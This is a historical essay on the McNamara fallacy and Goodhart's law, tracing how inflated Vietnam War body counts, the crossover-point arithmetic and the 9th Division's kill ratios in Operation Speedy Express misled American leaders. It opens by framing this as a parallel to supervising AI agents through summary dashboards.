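# The McNamara fallacy: steering a war, and AI agents, by reported numbers

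## Robert McNamara, the fallacy named after him, and how the war was reported

The McNamara fallacy is the error of deciding only by what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or unreal. It is named after Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. Writers usually illustrate it with the Vietnam War, in which the United States tried to stop a communist insurgency backed by North Vietnam from overthrowing the South Vietnamese government. American headquarters reported progress in numbers, above all counts of enemy dead. The United States was winning by many of those numbers, but it withdrew its troops in 1973, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

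Doctors have since applied the term to cancer trials that record how long a tumour stays in check but not whether patients live longer or better. People now have the same worry about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps and then report the result. Someone who runs dozens of agents can't read everything they did, and follows the work through a dashboard of summary figures. Whether that person is repeating McNamara's mistake depends on what the mistake was, and the popular version of the story is too simple in several places.

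### McNamara before Vietnam

McNamara trusted figures because relying on them had mostly worked well for him. In 1940 he took a post teaching accounting at Harvard Business School, according to Invention & Technology's *The Outsider*, a history of his years in the car industry. In May 1942 the Army Air Forces sought academics to teach officers statistical methods, and McNamara signed up. He joined the Statistical Control office under Colonel Charles "Tex" Thornton, which kept track of planes, crews, bombs and fuel across the world. By accurately counting crews and planes and rescheduling them, he got 30 percent more flying hours out of General Curtis LeMay's B-29 bombers.

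Conditions for measurement were close to ideal because the air force owned everything it was counting, and hours in the air were close to what LeMay wanted. In Vietnam, the US military did not own everything it counted, and what it counted was not close to what it wanted.

After the war Thornton persuaded Henry Ford II, who had just taken over his grandfather's failing company, to hire him and nine fellow officers as a team. The company had never had a certified audit. An accounting firm tried for a year to do one and gave up. The ten, nicknamed the "Whiz Kids", split the company into divisions and produced its first coordinated production schedule and first cash-flow forecast. McNamara became controller at 32, head of the Ford Division in 1955, and vice president over all the car divisions in 1957. He became president in November 1960, and 34 days later accepted John F. Kennedy's offer to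 run the Pentagon.

McNamara's record at Ford doesn't fit very well with the caricature of a man who cared only about the available numbers. He opposed the Edsel, probably the most famous product failure in American business, from the start. He turned the two-seat Thunderbird into a four-seater against the wishes of enthusiasts, and it sold more than 90,000 in 1960, far more than the old version ever had. He also built the marketing of the 1956 Fords around safety features such as seat belts, although no sales figures supported doing so. Chevrolet's lead over Ford grew from 67,000 cars to 190,000, and for a while his job was in danger, but he didn't drop the subject of safety.

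The way he treated people who knew things he didn't does fit. Car bodies had grown too big for the company's old paint-drying ovens, so McNamara suggested building each car in two pieces, painting them, and welding them together. A manufacturing executive told him the weld would badly weaken the structure. When McNamara persisted, the executive snapped that he didn't know "a goddamn thing" about how Ford built its cars. After that, McNamara shut him out of all later discussions of the idea.

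McNamara believed, according to The New York Review of Books, that managers had to direct an organisation from the top because only those who could view its operations as a whole could reach maximum efficiency. He brought that belief to the Pentagon. Klein (2008), in *McNamara on Management*, quotes the Harvard business professor Abraham Zaleznik, who credits McNamara and his subordinates with long-range cycles for buying weapons. McNamara also tried to make the services share a common aircraft, but the Navy, which had to fly from carriers, refused. Before McNamara, according to American Heritage, the Pentagon had settled such questions by intuition, bargaining between the services and congressional politics. His young civilian analysts, some of whom later staffed his Systems Analysis office, used statistics instead. They made many enemies and contributed to important decisions on military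 spending.

That seems like a clear improvement. A diligent staff can find out the costs and quantities needed to choose between two weapons. It is much less obvious what they should find out to know whether a guerrilla war is going well.

### Where the name came from

Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist with his own market research firm, coined the term on 15 October 1971. The occasion was "The New Odds", a speech to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York, and the trade magazine *Sales Management* printed a version a month later. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the magazine's wording. The fallacy begins with "a complex problem that is full of intangibles" and a person who measures only the parts that are easy to quantify. Yankelovich described the decline in four steps:

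1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. He thought this fine "as far as it goes".
2. Disregard the rest, "or give it an arbitrary quantitative value". This he called artificial and misleading.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure isn't very important. "This is blindness."
4. Say that what is hard to measure doesn't exist. "This is suicide."

Accounts of the fallacy often omit the second half of step two, which is giving an arbitrary number to what can't easily be measured. An older copy of Wikipedia's *McNamara fallacy*, for instance, garbles the line so that it mentions only disregarding such things. This omission matters because an invented number can do more harm than a blank, which at least shows the reader what isn't known.

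Accounts differ on whether Yankelovich had Ford or Vietnam in mind. The same Wikipedia text ties his remark to McNamara's two months as president of Ford, while other accounts say he blamed McNamara's method for the American defeat in the war. His own example came from Ford. According to Jono's *The McNamara Fallacy*, an issue of the illustrated newsletter Sketchplanations, Yankelovich had shared research on small cars with the company while McNamara worked there. The people who assessed it kept the demographic and other quantitative findings and discarded the findings about what small cars meant to people, which Yankelovich thought more significant. That account doesn't limit the episode to McNamara's two months as president, and he had been at Ford since 1946. But Yankelovich's target was wider than Ford. He told his audience that both business and government had justly celebrated McNamara's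 method, and that the fallacy threatened many parts of American life. In 1971 most listeners must have thought of the war, but there is little evidence that he derived the fallacy from body counts. He also praised McNamara as "a brilliant and dedicated man". The phrase later spread through Charles Handy's book *The Empty Raincoat*, according to *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry* (Kelleher, 2021).

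At Ford, McNamara wanted to know who was buying the Volkswagen Beetle, and his researcher answered with a demographic group, young and affluent professionals. McNamara then pushed through a small car of his own, the Falcon, which was priced at $1,912 and reached sales of 600,000 a year. It is hard to see what Ford lost, if anything, by ignoring what small cars meant to people. The fallacy is a fault in reasoning, and faulty reasoning sometimes leads to good results. Likewise, the American defeat in Vietnam doesn't by itself show that relying on counts caused it.

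### Ignoring and gaming

A metric is a number that someone reports regularly to show how an undertaking is going. A proxy is a metric that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Collateral damage* describes journalists who wanted to rank American universities by educational quality. They could not measure this, so they used the share of students who returned for a second year, the share who graduated, and the share of living alumni who donated.

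Even if universities ignore the ranking, it can mislead a parent who forgets that it doesn't measure good teaching. That is the McNamara fallacy, and the fault lies with the person reading the number. Now suppose a university's president gets a bonus for rising in the ranking and starts asking every graduate for five dollars. The share of graduates who donate goes up, but the teaching doesn't change. This is Goodhart's law: a measure loses its value as a measure once someone rewards people for moving it.

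The fallacy concerns what leaders ignore, while Goodhart's law concerns how subordinates respond when they are judged by the figures. Either can happen alone. A general with honest figures can still ignore whatever they leave out, and one who promotes officers by the figures will get bad ones even if he privately doubts them all. The two problems also need different remedies, because an audit can catch an inflated number but won't supply a fact that nobody thought to collect. Popular accounts of Vietnam tend to treat them as the same problem.

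A related mistake is surrogation, in which a person comes to treat the measure as the goal itself. For example, a university president might at first regard donations as a hint about graduates' satisfaction, but later think of the donation rate as satisfaction. This can happen without a bonus or any dishonesty, and it makes the fallacy very easy to commit, because a person who has confused the measure with the goal no longer sees that anything is missing.

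Managing by reported numbers usually leaves out situated judgment, meaning an assessment by someone with direct knowledge of the place and people concerned. Edward Lansdale, an American air force general who specialised in counterinsurgency and spent years in Vietnam, gave an example in a WGBH interview, *Conclusion to Lansdale's first service in Vietnam*. South Vietnam's president and vice president had come to mistrust each other, and Lansdale believed that by staying on he could have reconciled them by making them talk face to face. A monthly table would probably have had no place for that judgment. Situated judgments are also hard for outsiders to check. Officials in Washington probably could not have verified this one, and Lansdale may well have overrated his own influence.

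Few critics of metrics want to abandon them. The historian Jerry Muller writes in *The Tyranny of Metrics* that his target is "metric fixation", not the measurement of performance itself. In *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Strauch (1974) argues that quantitative tools distort "squishy" problems when analysts forget the tools' limits. The Vietnam War was an extreme example of such a problem.

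### A war without a front line

In the Second World War, newspaper readers could follow progress by looking at the front line on a map. The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, mostly held no front line. American troops could clear a valley and, within days of leaving, not know who controlled it.

*Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military has judged the progress of its wars, calls Vietnam the first systematic effort to measure progress in a counterinsurgency. It also finds that demand for such assessments, especially from senior officials, rises when progress is hard to see. Leaders will therefore want metrics most in the wars where good metrics are hardest to find.

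McNamara's own requests illustrate the pressure. At a conference in Honolulu in July 1962, he asked General Paul Harkins, who headed the US Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), in Saigon, how long it would take to eliminate the Viet Cong as a significant force. Harkins answered that it would take about a year from the time South Vietnam's forces became fully operational and began pressing the enemy in all areas. McNamara reportedly told Harkins's successor, General William Westmoreland, that he wanted a graph showing whether the United States was winning or losing.

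These were reasonable things for a defence secretary to ask. He was answerable for the money and the lives, and he could not walk through every district. Without numbers, he would have had to rely on the word of his generals, which was hardly safer. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, found that optimism dominated official thinking in 1962 and 1963. But *The Fall of 1963*, a chapter on McNamara's policy in those years, reports that the CIA, General Maxwell Taylor and the ambassador in Saigon, among others, all privately thought at one time or another that the war might be nearing a stalemate. They kept these doubts to themselves or shared them in conversation, and the doubts did not appear in any graph.

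### From a firefight to a graph

The following example traces one report up the chain of command. Suppose that in 1967 a rifle company, about a hundred men under a captain, comes under fire at dusk from a tree line beside a village. The company calls in artillery, and after twenty minutes the shooting stops. Two Americans are dead. In the morning the men find four bodies, one rifle and some trails of blood.

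The captain knows by now that two of the dead had no weapons near them and may have been farmers. He also knows that the villagers left the path before the first shot, so they knew about the ambush, and that none of them gave a warning. He has his own view of why they kept quiet, and of whether the local government official, who sleeps in the district town, has any authority here after dark.

He radios his battalion with the place, the time, the American losses, the enemy dead and the weapons his men captured. He reports the four bodies as four enemy dead, or six if he allows for the blood trails, and mostly leaves out his reasons for doubt.

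The battalion's staff log the action and send the report through brigade to division, where other staff officers add it to the rest of that day's reports. The combined total leaves out the village, and an officer at division who sees 23 enemy dead can't tell whether they died in one fight or nine. The form also has no column for the villagers' silence, which was arguably the most important fact of the day.

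MACV then adds the division's total to those from other American divisions, South Vietnamese units, and air strikes. A soldier counted some of the bodies by turning them over, while a pilot estimated others from the air, and nobody can separate the two kinds of count once they are added together. Combining the figures also hides a province that is getting worse when another is doing well.

From Saigon the figures go through the Pacific Command in Honolulu to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and to McNamara's office, which receives a monthly total for the country. The ambush is now a tiny part of one point on a line graph. In practice, nobody reading the graph can trace that point back to the captain, who could have answered the obvious questions in five minutes.

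No one in this example has lied. The numbers get through because staff officers can add them, and a captain's opinion of one village doesn't add to another captain's opinion of the next. Each headquarters has to shorten what it passes on, so it keeps what adds. The result is that the person who directs from the top, and who wants to see operations as a whole, receives the most heavily selected picture of anyone. Yankelovich's first two steps happen on the reporting forms, before the secretary has read anything. What remained in McNamara's power was to refuse the third, and to assume that something important had probably dropped out on the way up. (Once commanders judge their officers by the totals, each level also has a reason to round upward, and Goodhart's law comes on top of all this.)

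### Lansdale, FitzGerald and the colonel at Danang

McNamara had sources outside the reporting chain. He travelled to Vietnam, the CIA briefed him, and he could call in people like Lansdale. Much of his reputation rests on three anecdotes about how he used these sources, and some of the anecdotes are better evidence than others.

The most popular story about McNamara and numbers is also the least reliable. According to the story, McNamara was listing metrics for following the war early in 1962 when Lansdale told him that he had left out an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of the ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara erased it and remarked sarcastically that Lansdale couldn't measure it. Wikipedia takes this from *Why Vietnam Matters*, a book by Rufus Phillips, who had served under Lansdale in Saigon in the 1950s. The book was published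 in 2008, 46 years after the conversation. Lansdale had built his career on the claim that peasants' loyalty decides such wars, and the story reflects very well on him. Something like it may have happened, but there is no good reason to trust details such as the pencil and the eraser.

Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA officer, briefed McNamara on Vietnam every week, and there are two accounts of how he warned McNamara about relying on statistics. The better-known one is in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) by David Halberstam, who had covered the war for the *New York Times*. In it, FitzGerald bluntly tells McNamara in 1964 that most of the statistics are meaningless and that a much harder time lies ahead. McNamara nods curtly and never asks him to brief again. In the other account, an article titled *McNamara: The Light That Failed*, probably written by the columnist Stewart Alsop in 1967,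 FitzGerald asks permission to make a personal comment. He grants that facts and figures are useful but says that nobody can judge a war by them: "You have to have an instinct, a feel." His instinct was that the United States was in for a rougher time than the figures indicated.

The two accounts agree on the weekly meetings, the statistics and the warning, which is decent support for the core of the story. They differ in tone, and if the article is from 1967, the harsher version is the later one. Halberstam's date is doubtful too, since FitzGerald had moved from the CIA's Far East division to its Cuban operations in 1963. It is also unclear what McNamara should have done with an instinct. FitzGerald turned out to be right, but plenty of officials had instincts about Vietnam in those years, and many of those instincts were optimistic. The sensible response was to ask what FitzGerald had noticed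 that gave him the feeling, but neither account mentions McNamara doing so.

Halberstam also told the Danang story seven years after the event, but this one has a named witness. In 1965 McNamara visited the Marines at Danang, on the northern coast of South Vietnam. A colonel stood at a sand table, a scale model of the terrain, and explained his own situation, the enemy's and his main problem. McNamara frowned, interrupted, and restated it all in numbers. The colonel caught on and finished the briefing in figures and percentages, so blatantly that a reporter in the tent, Jack Raymond of the *New York Times*, couldn't keep a straight face and went outside. When Raymond later mentioned how tough things looked at Danang, McNamara wanted to talk about the colonel instead, and called him "one of the finest officers I've ever met".

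Raymond is presumably the source, and he was present for both parts of the story. That McNamara was "not really taking it in" is Halberstam's inference, and Halberstam was not neutral; elsewhere in the book he calls McNamara "a fool". Still, this is the story to rely on if only one is used. It also fits the drying-oven episode at Ford, which happened years before people began trying to explain the lost war.

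Lansdale and FitzGerald told McNamara that his numbers left something out, but did not persuade him. In the Danang story, the colonel instead noticed which kind of answer his superior would listen to and switched to it in the middle of a briefing. He won high praise and, as far as anyone knows, falsified nothing.

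## Body counts and the attempt to outpace enemy replacements

American headquarters in Saigon wanted body counts from its units more than any other figure. A body count was the number of enemy dead a unit reported after an action. Headquarters wanted these counts partly because McNamara liked figures, but also because General Westmoreland was fighting a war of attrition. He hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the communists could replace them, so he needed some idea of how many they were losing.

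### The strategy as a sum

Westmoreland relied on attrition partly because he lacked alternatives. The historian Edwin Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that Washington never let the army invade North Vietnam or Laos on a large scale, so the army had to wear the enemy down inside South Vietnam.

Westmoreland described the strategy crudely in 1967: "We'll just go on bleeding them until Hanoi wakes up". The United States had decent reasons to expect this to work. It wanted only to keep the North from taking the South, so the North could give up and still survive as a state. Communist guerrillas had faded away in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya, and in Korea the communist side had settled for roughly the old border. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, concludes from such cases that the strategy was a mistake but a reasonable one.

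The strategy comes down to one line of arithmetic, usually worked out by the month:

*change in enemy strength = recruits in the South + men infiltrated from the North − losses*

Here, "losses" means everyone the enemy permanently loses to death, disability, capture or defection. The crossover point is reached when losses exceed recruits and infiltrators combined, so the enemy force begins to shrink.

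Even if enemy losses had exceeded replacements, the war would not have ended quickly. In 1967 MACV's official figure for total enemy strength was 297,000, which the CIA thought far too low. At a net loss of 2,000 men a month, a force that size would have taken more than twelve years to disappear. Westmoreland expected the enemy to give up long before then, but no one could calculate from these figures when that would happen.

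### From the goals of 1966 to the claim of 1967

In February 1966 Johnson, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk met Westmoreland and South Vietnam's leaders in Honolulu, and gave Westmoreland six goals for the year. Daddis (2019), in *Planning for a War in Paradise*, sets them out:

- raise the share of the population living in secure areas to 60 percent;
- raise the share of critical roads and railways open for use from 20 to 50 percent;
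- raise the share of enemy base areas destroyed by 30 points, to about half;
- defend the bases, towns and food-producing areas the government already held;
- bring another 235,000 people in priority areas under pacification, the programme for establishing government control and services in the countryside;
- by the end of the year, wear down enemy forces at least as fast as the enemy could field new men.

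Daddis argues that critics have focused on the last goal and ignored the other five, and the list supports him. But American officials could only urge the South Vietnamese government to do its part in pacification, while Westmoreland could order his own battalions to fight. It isn't surprising that the goal he had most control over came to overshadow the rest.

In October 1966, McNamara told Johnson in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that enemy deaths were "the one thing demonstrably going for us". He put them at more than 60,000 a year, even allowing for exaggeration, but added that the enemy could apparently more than replace them. *NIE 14.3 66*, a national intelligence estimate, suggested that the enemy's regular forces might finish the year with a net gain of about 50,000 men.

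MACV's own intelligence staff expected enemy replacements to keep exceeding losses in 1967. General Maxwell Taylor passed on its forecast in a January 1967 letter to Johnson (U.S. State Department, 1967). The staff estimated permanent enemy losses of 96,000 in 1966 and forecast 110,000 for 1967, or a little over 9,000 a month. It also expected the enemy to gain 7,000 infiltrators and 7,500 recruits a month, which would increase its forces by 64,000 over the year.

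Taylor suspected that this was too gloomy. The staff assumed 1.2 seriously wounded for each man killed, but he thought 2.2, the ratio suggested by South Vietnam's own casualties, was more reasonable. He may have been right, but his objection shows how imprecise the calculation was. A visitor could substantially raise the estimate of enemy losses by choosing a different ratio, even with the same body count.

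A few months later Westmoreland concluded that he had reached the crossover point. In his memoir *In Retrospect*, written with VanDeMark, McNamara contrasts this with a CIA report of 23 May 1967, which found that the communists were still expanding their main forces and could sustain their strength for another year. McNamara writes that the CIA was right about the enemy's staying power.

When Westmoreland came to Washington that April to discuss reinforcements, President Johnson asked him, according to *Crossover Points*, an article on the war, "When we add divisions, can't the enemy add divisions?" Westmoreland replied that with a little over two more divisions he would win, though it might take three years or longer. This didn't answer the question, because it treated enemy replacements as a fixed number that he could exceed. Hanoi's leaders could send more men when they lost more, and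 they could also limit their losses by avoiding battle.

### How a unit made a count

The captain in the earlier example found four bodies by a tree line, two of which may have been farmers. Counts like his were by far MACV's most important source of real data on enemy losses, according to Moïse. The soldiers who had just fought usually did the counting, walking over the ground when it was safe enough, and nobody independent checked their counts.

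Body counts were inaccurate for several reasons. A dead guerrilla without a uniform looked much like a farmer, especially if someone had taken his rifle. In free-fire zones, where troops could shoot without first identifying a target, American forces counted everyone they killed as an enemy. Philip Caputo, a Marine officer who became a journalist, recalled the rule of thumb in his memoir: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." Captured weapons offered a rough check because soldiers could hand them in for someone else to count. In the early 1960s officials had tracked the ratio of weapons captured by the two sides, and Moïse considers those figures much more reliable than the ones for enemy dead. A unit that reported many bodies but few weapons, as the 9th Infantry Division later did, should have raised doubts.

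Double counting was also easy. If the captain's company and the artillery battery that supported it each claim the four dead, the division's total rises by eight. Mueller thinks this was common and notes that the North Vietnamese made the same mistake when observers in different places each reported the same downed American aircraft.

MACV then added an estimate of the men who had left the battlefield with wounds that would kill or permanently disable them. It assumed 28 such men for every hundred known dead, and by 1967 it had raised this to 35. At the higher rate, the captain's four bodies became 5.4 permanent losses, although he may have killed only two guerrillas.

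Some such allowance was reasonable, because wounded men do die later. But for nearly two years, MACV added presumed deaths from wounds to the enemy's losses while leaving actual ones out of South Vietnam's. Until late 1967 it took South Vietnam's combat deaths from reports that covered only men who died promptly, not those who died in medical care. Including the later deaths raised the 1966 figure from 9,469 to 11,953. The low figures encouraged Americans to complain that the South Vietnamese weren't doing their share of the fighting.

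Other errors made the counts too low. The communists worked hard to remove and hide their dead, and most shells and bombs fell where no American would ever look for bodies. In one message, the US embassy asked how anyone could learn who had been inside the hundreds of structures and boats that air strikes and gunfire destroyed every day. Often nobody knew whether there had been a target. *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, a History News Network tribute to a former officer who later surveyed the war's generals, quotes an officer who asked on his second day in Vietnam who chose the "intelligence targets" for night firing in his zone. A first lieutenant came in and picked points at random on a map, as had been done for several months.

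### Why officers rounded up

MACV put heavy pressure on commanders to report high counts, and Moïse writes that an officer who didn't report them damaged his chances of promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later the American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, said that someone would call him on the radio after a battle and ask for his body count. If he said he didn't know, the caller would reply, "Well, make one up. We have to report a body count." Eventually he would say 250 to get rid of the caller.

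The person on the radio needed a number to put in a report, whether or not it was true, and "unknown" was apparently not an acceptable entry. The exchange is a clear example of Yankelovich's second step, giving "an arbitrary quantitative value" to what nobody has measured.

Short commands made the problem worse. Officers typically held a command for about six months, according to the History News Network tribute. That was too little time to win over a district, or for anyone to find out that an officer had lost it, but a commander could report a body count after any fight.

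The Army's own junior officers reported that body counts were inflated. In the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), young officers from the combat arms described superiors who gave them quotas and sent them out to recount until they had enough. Their dominant response was that "nobody out there believes the body count". They complained during the war, so hindsight about the defeat can't explain what they said. But the complaints don't show how large the inflation was, because an officer could know that his own battalion's figure was false without knowing the error in the national total.

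Deborah Nelson, writing about the Army's own files on war crimes, lists the body count among the policies that led to atrocities, a worse result than inflated paperwork, since the count "meted out rewards through a tally of corpses". An officer who wants a higher count can invent bodies or tell his men to shoot at anyone who runs, and the report sent to Saigon looks the same either way.

Goodhart's law can also apply when nobody lies or commits a crime. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. A Vietnamese naval officer quoted by Moïse recalled that the patrols then went where they could search many boats quickly, rather than where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong. This made the patrols worse at their job, even if they reported their searches accurately.

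### An illustrative month

The following example shows how much depended on such errors. Its numbers are invented, except for two of the adjustments. Suppose units report 10,000 enemy dead in a month, and the enemy replaces 8,000 men. By the reported count, enemy deaths exceed replacements by 2,000, so the United States has passed the crossover point.

Cutting the count by 30 percent, which analysts in the Systems Analysis office considered the minimum correction, leaves 7,000. If a quarter of those were civilians, 5,250 remain, and the enemy force grew by 2,750 men in a month that headquarters reported as a success.

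This is the usual way to make the point, and it is a bit unfair to MACV. The 30 percent seems already to allow for civilians, as Mueller points out, so taking off another quarter removes some of them twice. The example also leaves out the wounded. If MACV's allowance of 35 per hundred was right, the results look like this:

| Treatment of the 10,000 reported dead | Enemy dead | With the allowance for wounded |
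|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | 10,000 | 13,500 |
| Cut by 30 percent | 7,000 | 9,450 |
| Cut by 30 percent, then remove a quarter as civilians | 5,250 | about 7,090 |

Three of the six results are above 8,000 and three are below, so people could defend assumptions that either produced the crossover point or ruled it out, depending on what they wanted to believe.

The evidence for the 30 percent figure was also weak. Westmoreland's side had compared the 1966 count with 70 captured enemy documents and confirmed it to within 1.8 percent. The Systems Analysis office found from the same documents that the count was at least 30 percent too high. Since the two staffs reached such different answers, the documents probably can't settle the matter. The replacement figures were just as uncertain, because MACV had to infer them largely from documents and prisoners.

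### What the generals said

In September 1974, after the American withdrawal but before South Vietnam fell, Douglas Kinnard sent a questionnaire to the 173 Army generals who had held command positions in the war. Two-thirds of them replied. Mueller reprints the question on the body count, which offered three descriptions:

- 61 percent chose "often inflated";
- 26 percent chose "within reason accurate";
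- 3 percent chose "underestimated", even after MACV's addition for wounded who died later;
- 10 percent gave another answer or none.

When surveyed, 61 percent of the generals chose the option that the counts were often inflated. Some later accounts say they called the counts "grossly exaggerated", but that stronger phrase comes from one respondent's comment, which blamed McNamara's and Westmoreland's interest in the figures. Mueller complains that the option was vague, since a general could easily think that counts were often inflated and still accurate within reason. He finds it rather impressive that a quarter of the generals chose "accurate".

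The written comments were much harsher than the options. One general called the count "a fake – totally worthless", and another called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". Still, the 61 percent represents about 70 of roughly 115 respondents, and a third of the generals didn't answer. The survey is good evidence that inflation was common knowledge among the people who received the counts, but it doesn't show by what percentage to correct them. Many of these generals presumably passed the figures upward themselves at the time.

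### Against Vietnam's own figures

The Defense Department's final total for communist battle deaths was 950,765. Vietnam's Ministry of Defence later published a total of 849,018 military dead. The American figure is 12 percent higher, but the two totals cover different years and different kinds of death, so the difference does not measure how accurate the American count was.

| Source | What it covers | Years | Number |
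|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Communist battle deaths | 1965–74 | 950,765 |
| The same, cut by 30 percent | Communist battle deaths | 1965–74 | about 665,500 |
| Mueller's estimate | Communist battle deaths | whole war | 500,000–600,000 |
| Guenter Lewy's estimate, quoted by Mueller | Communist battle deaths, civilians removed | 1965–74 | 444,000 |
| Vietnam's Ministry of Defence | Military dead from all causes | 1955–75 | 849,018 |
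| The same, without the third who died outside combat | Military combat deaths | 1955–75 | about 566,000 |

The closest comparison is between the two sides' figures for combat deaths, and there the American total is about two-thirds higher than the Vietnamese one, even though it covers half as many years. The Vietnamese figure is uncertain too, because Vietnam also lists 300,000 or more soldiers whose bodies no one has found, and it isn't clear how many of them the ministry had already included. When General Vo Nguyen Giap, the North's defence minister, was asked in 1969 about an American claim that he had lost half a million men, he answered "That's quite exact," though he may have been showing off his indifference to losses.

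Moïse judges the total less harshly than Mueller does. He doesn't dispute the lying, but he thinks the deaths Americans never saw roughly equaled the ones they invented, and perhaps exceeded them. His claim covers all communist deaths, including those from disease, which killed many men on the march south. The right comparison is therefore the ministry's figure for deaths from all causes, and the American total is fairly close to it.

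He could well be right about the total, but the body count would still be a poor guide to running the war, because errors that cancel over ten years and a whole country don't cancel in one province in one month. Ambitious units invented bodies. Other bodies went uncounted where air strikes had hit and along jungle trails. A general comparing two divisions would mainly see the difference in how freely they reported kills.

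### Whether an accurate count would have helped

McNamara defended the body count to the end of his life, arguing that the strategy required it. "But things you can count, you ought to count," he wrote in his memoir, and loss of life is one of those things in a war of attrition. He seems right on that point. If MACV had refused to estimate enemy losses, Westmoreland would have been pursuing attrition blindly, which is worse than pursuing it with a bad number. The body count was also only one of dozens of things that MACV measured. HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, a review of another book by Daddis, mentions 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

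The enemy's losses were also real. Even by Mueller's reduced estimate, the communists lost 2.5 to 3 percent of their prewar population in battle. Of the hundreds of countries that took part in international wars after 1816, only a handful lost as much as 2 percent, mostly in the two world wars. Japan lost about 1.4 percent in the Second World War and surrendered. Nearly all of modern history therefore supported an American official who believed in 1966 that no government could bear such losses.

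Honestly reported figures could sometimes show that the war was going badly. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to argue that it was. McNamara was furious and asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk to make sure it didn't happen again, but by December he was admitting that the bureau was right.

By October 1966 McNamara was reading the figures better. In his memorandum to Johnson, he gave the number of enemy deaths, allowed for exaggeration, and then wrote that the enemy's morale showed no sign of breaking. On what he called "the important war", the one for the people's cooperation, he thought the United States was no better off than before and perhaps worse. The memorandum is hard to reconcile with anecdotes in which he believed only in what he could count. His figure for enemy deaths was probably good enough, but he saw that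 it didn't show whether the United States was winning. He recommended levelling off at 470,000 American troops.

Even a perfect body count could not have shown whether the guerrillas in a quiet district were dead or waiting, or whether villagers would support the government once the shooting stopped. Above all, it could not have shown how many deaths Hanoi would accept. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *The Vietnam War in Retrospect*, a review of two books on the war, calls the communists' will to fight the most important factor and one that nobody could translate into numbers.

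Researchers could still study enemy morale. Konrad Kellen of RAND worked from long interviews with North Vietnamese and Viet Cong prisoners. He found that they were sure of winning, although their leaders kept telling them the war would be long, and that their morale recovered after every defeat. He could not see how it could be broken. Prisoners are not a random sample, and Kellen might have misjudged them. But his conclusion came from evidence that other people could read and dispute, which makes it more useful to a defence secretary than Desmond FitzGerald's instinct.

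American will mattered just as much, and the count of enemy dead was an even worse measure of it. In a reply published with Mueller's article, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that the war was about who would govern Vietnam, a question that mattered far more to Hanoi than to Washington. Hanoi "preferred endless war to defeat", while the American public was eventually willing to accept defeat to end the war.

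The two kinds of evidence conflicted most sharply in 1968. At the end of January the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, and they kept up heavy fighting until June. By then they were losing men at a rate of about 350,000 a year, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *North Vietnam's Ability To Withstand Manpower Attrition* (1968), roughly three times what MACV had forecast for 1967. Even so, the Chiefs agreed with the CIA that Hanoi could maintain the current strength of its forces beyond 1969. They wrote that "the arithmetic does not support a hope" of winning by attrition alone within two years. Johnson had already rejected most of the military's February request to raise the force in Vietnam from 506,000 to about 732,000, agreeing to add only about 30,000.

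## Operation Speedy Express: a division managed for kills

Operation Speedy Express was an American offensive that ran from December 1968 to May 1969 in the Mekong Delta, the densely populated rice country south of Saigon. The 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy soldiers but captured only 748 weapons. The gap between those two figures led a reporter to investigate, and in 1972 the Army's Inspector General concluded that there had probably been thousands of civilian casualties.

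Peace talks in Paris had begun in earnest, and American officials wanted to bring the delta's nearly six million people under the South Vietnamese government's control. The offensive supported this effort, which the officials called a "land rush". *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008), an investigation based on Army files and interviews with veterans, reports that State Department officials had worried that large American forces would kill many of the delta's people. The division had 8,000 infantrymen, 50 artillery pieces and 50 helicopters, and the air force flew 3,381 strikes in support.

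### How Ewell and Hunt ran the division

Major General Julian Ewell commanded the division until April 1969. In an earlier post he had learned about operations research, the mathematical analysis of military operations. Colonel Ira Hunt was his chief of staff and, for a time, one of his brigade commanders. Hunt was an engineer who also worked on management planning in the office of the Secretary of Defense.

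The Army later had Ewell and Hunt write up their methods. *Sharpening the Combat Edge* (Ewell and Hunt, 1974) describes a blend of "military judgment, data collection, and simple problem solving techniques". It starts with managing personnel and getting more use out of helicopters. Both could be measured about as well as McNamara had been able to measure the operations of LeMay's bombers.

Ewell and Hunt applied the same approach to finding the enemy. Infantry sweeps often found nobody, because guerrillas stayed in their bunkers or slipped away along the canals. Henry Emerson, a brigade commander, replaced the sweeps with a method he called the Jitterbug, in which helicopters moved troops quickly from place to place until they found a large enemy group. At night, helicopter crews hunted with early night-vision devices. Snipers also shot people at long range.

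The division sent its results up the chain of command as a kill ratio, the number of enemy dead reported for each American killed. The historical American average was about 10 to 1. Turse's book *Kill Anything That Moves* gives the division's ratio as 24 to 1 in the first month of Speedy Express, 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April, though his article gives 76 to 1 for March. By April the division accounted for a third of the enemy dead reported by the eight American divisions the Pentagon was tracking. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor at MACV, called the division's performance "magnificent" when he promoted Ewell, who went on to lead the largest American combat command in the world.

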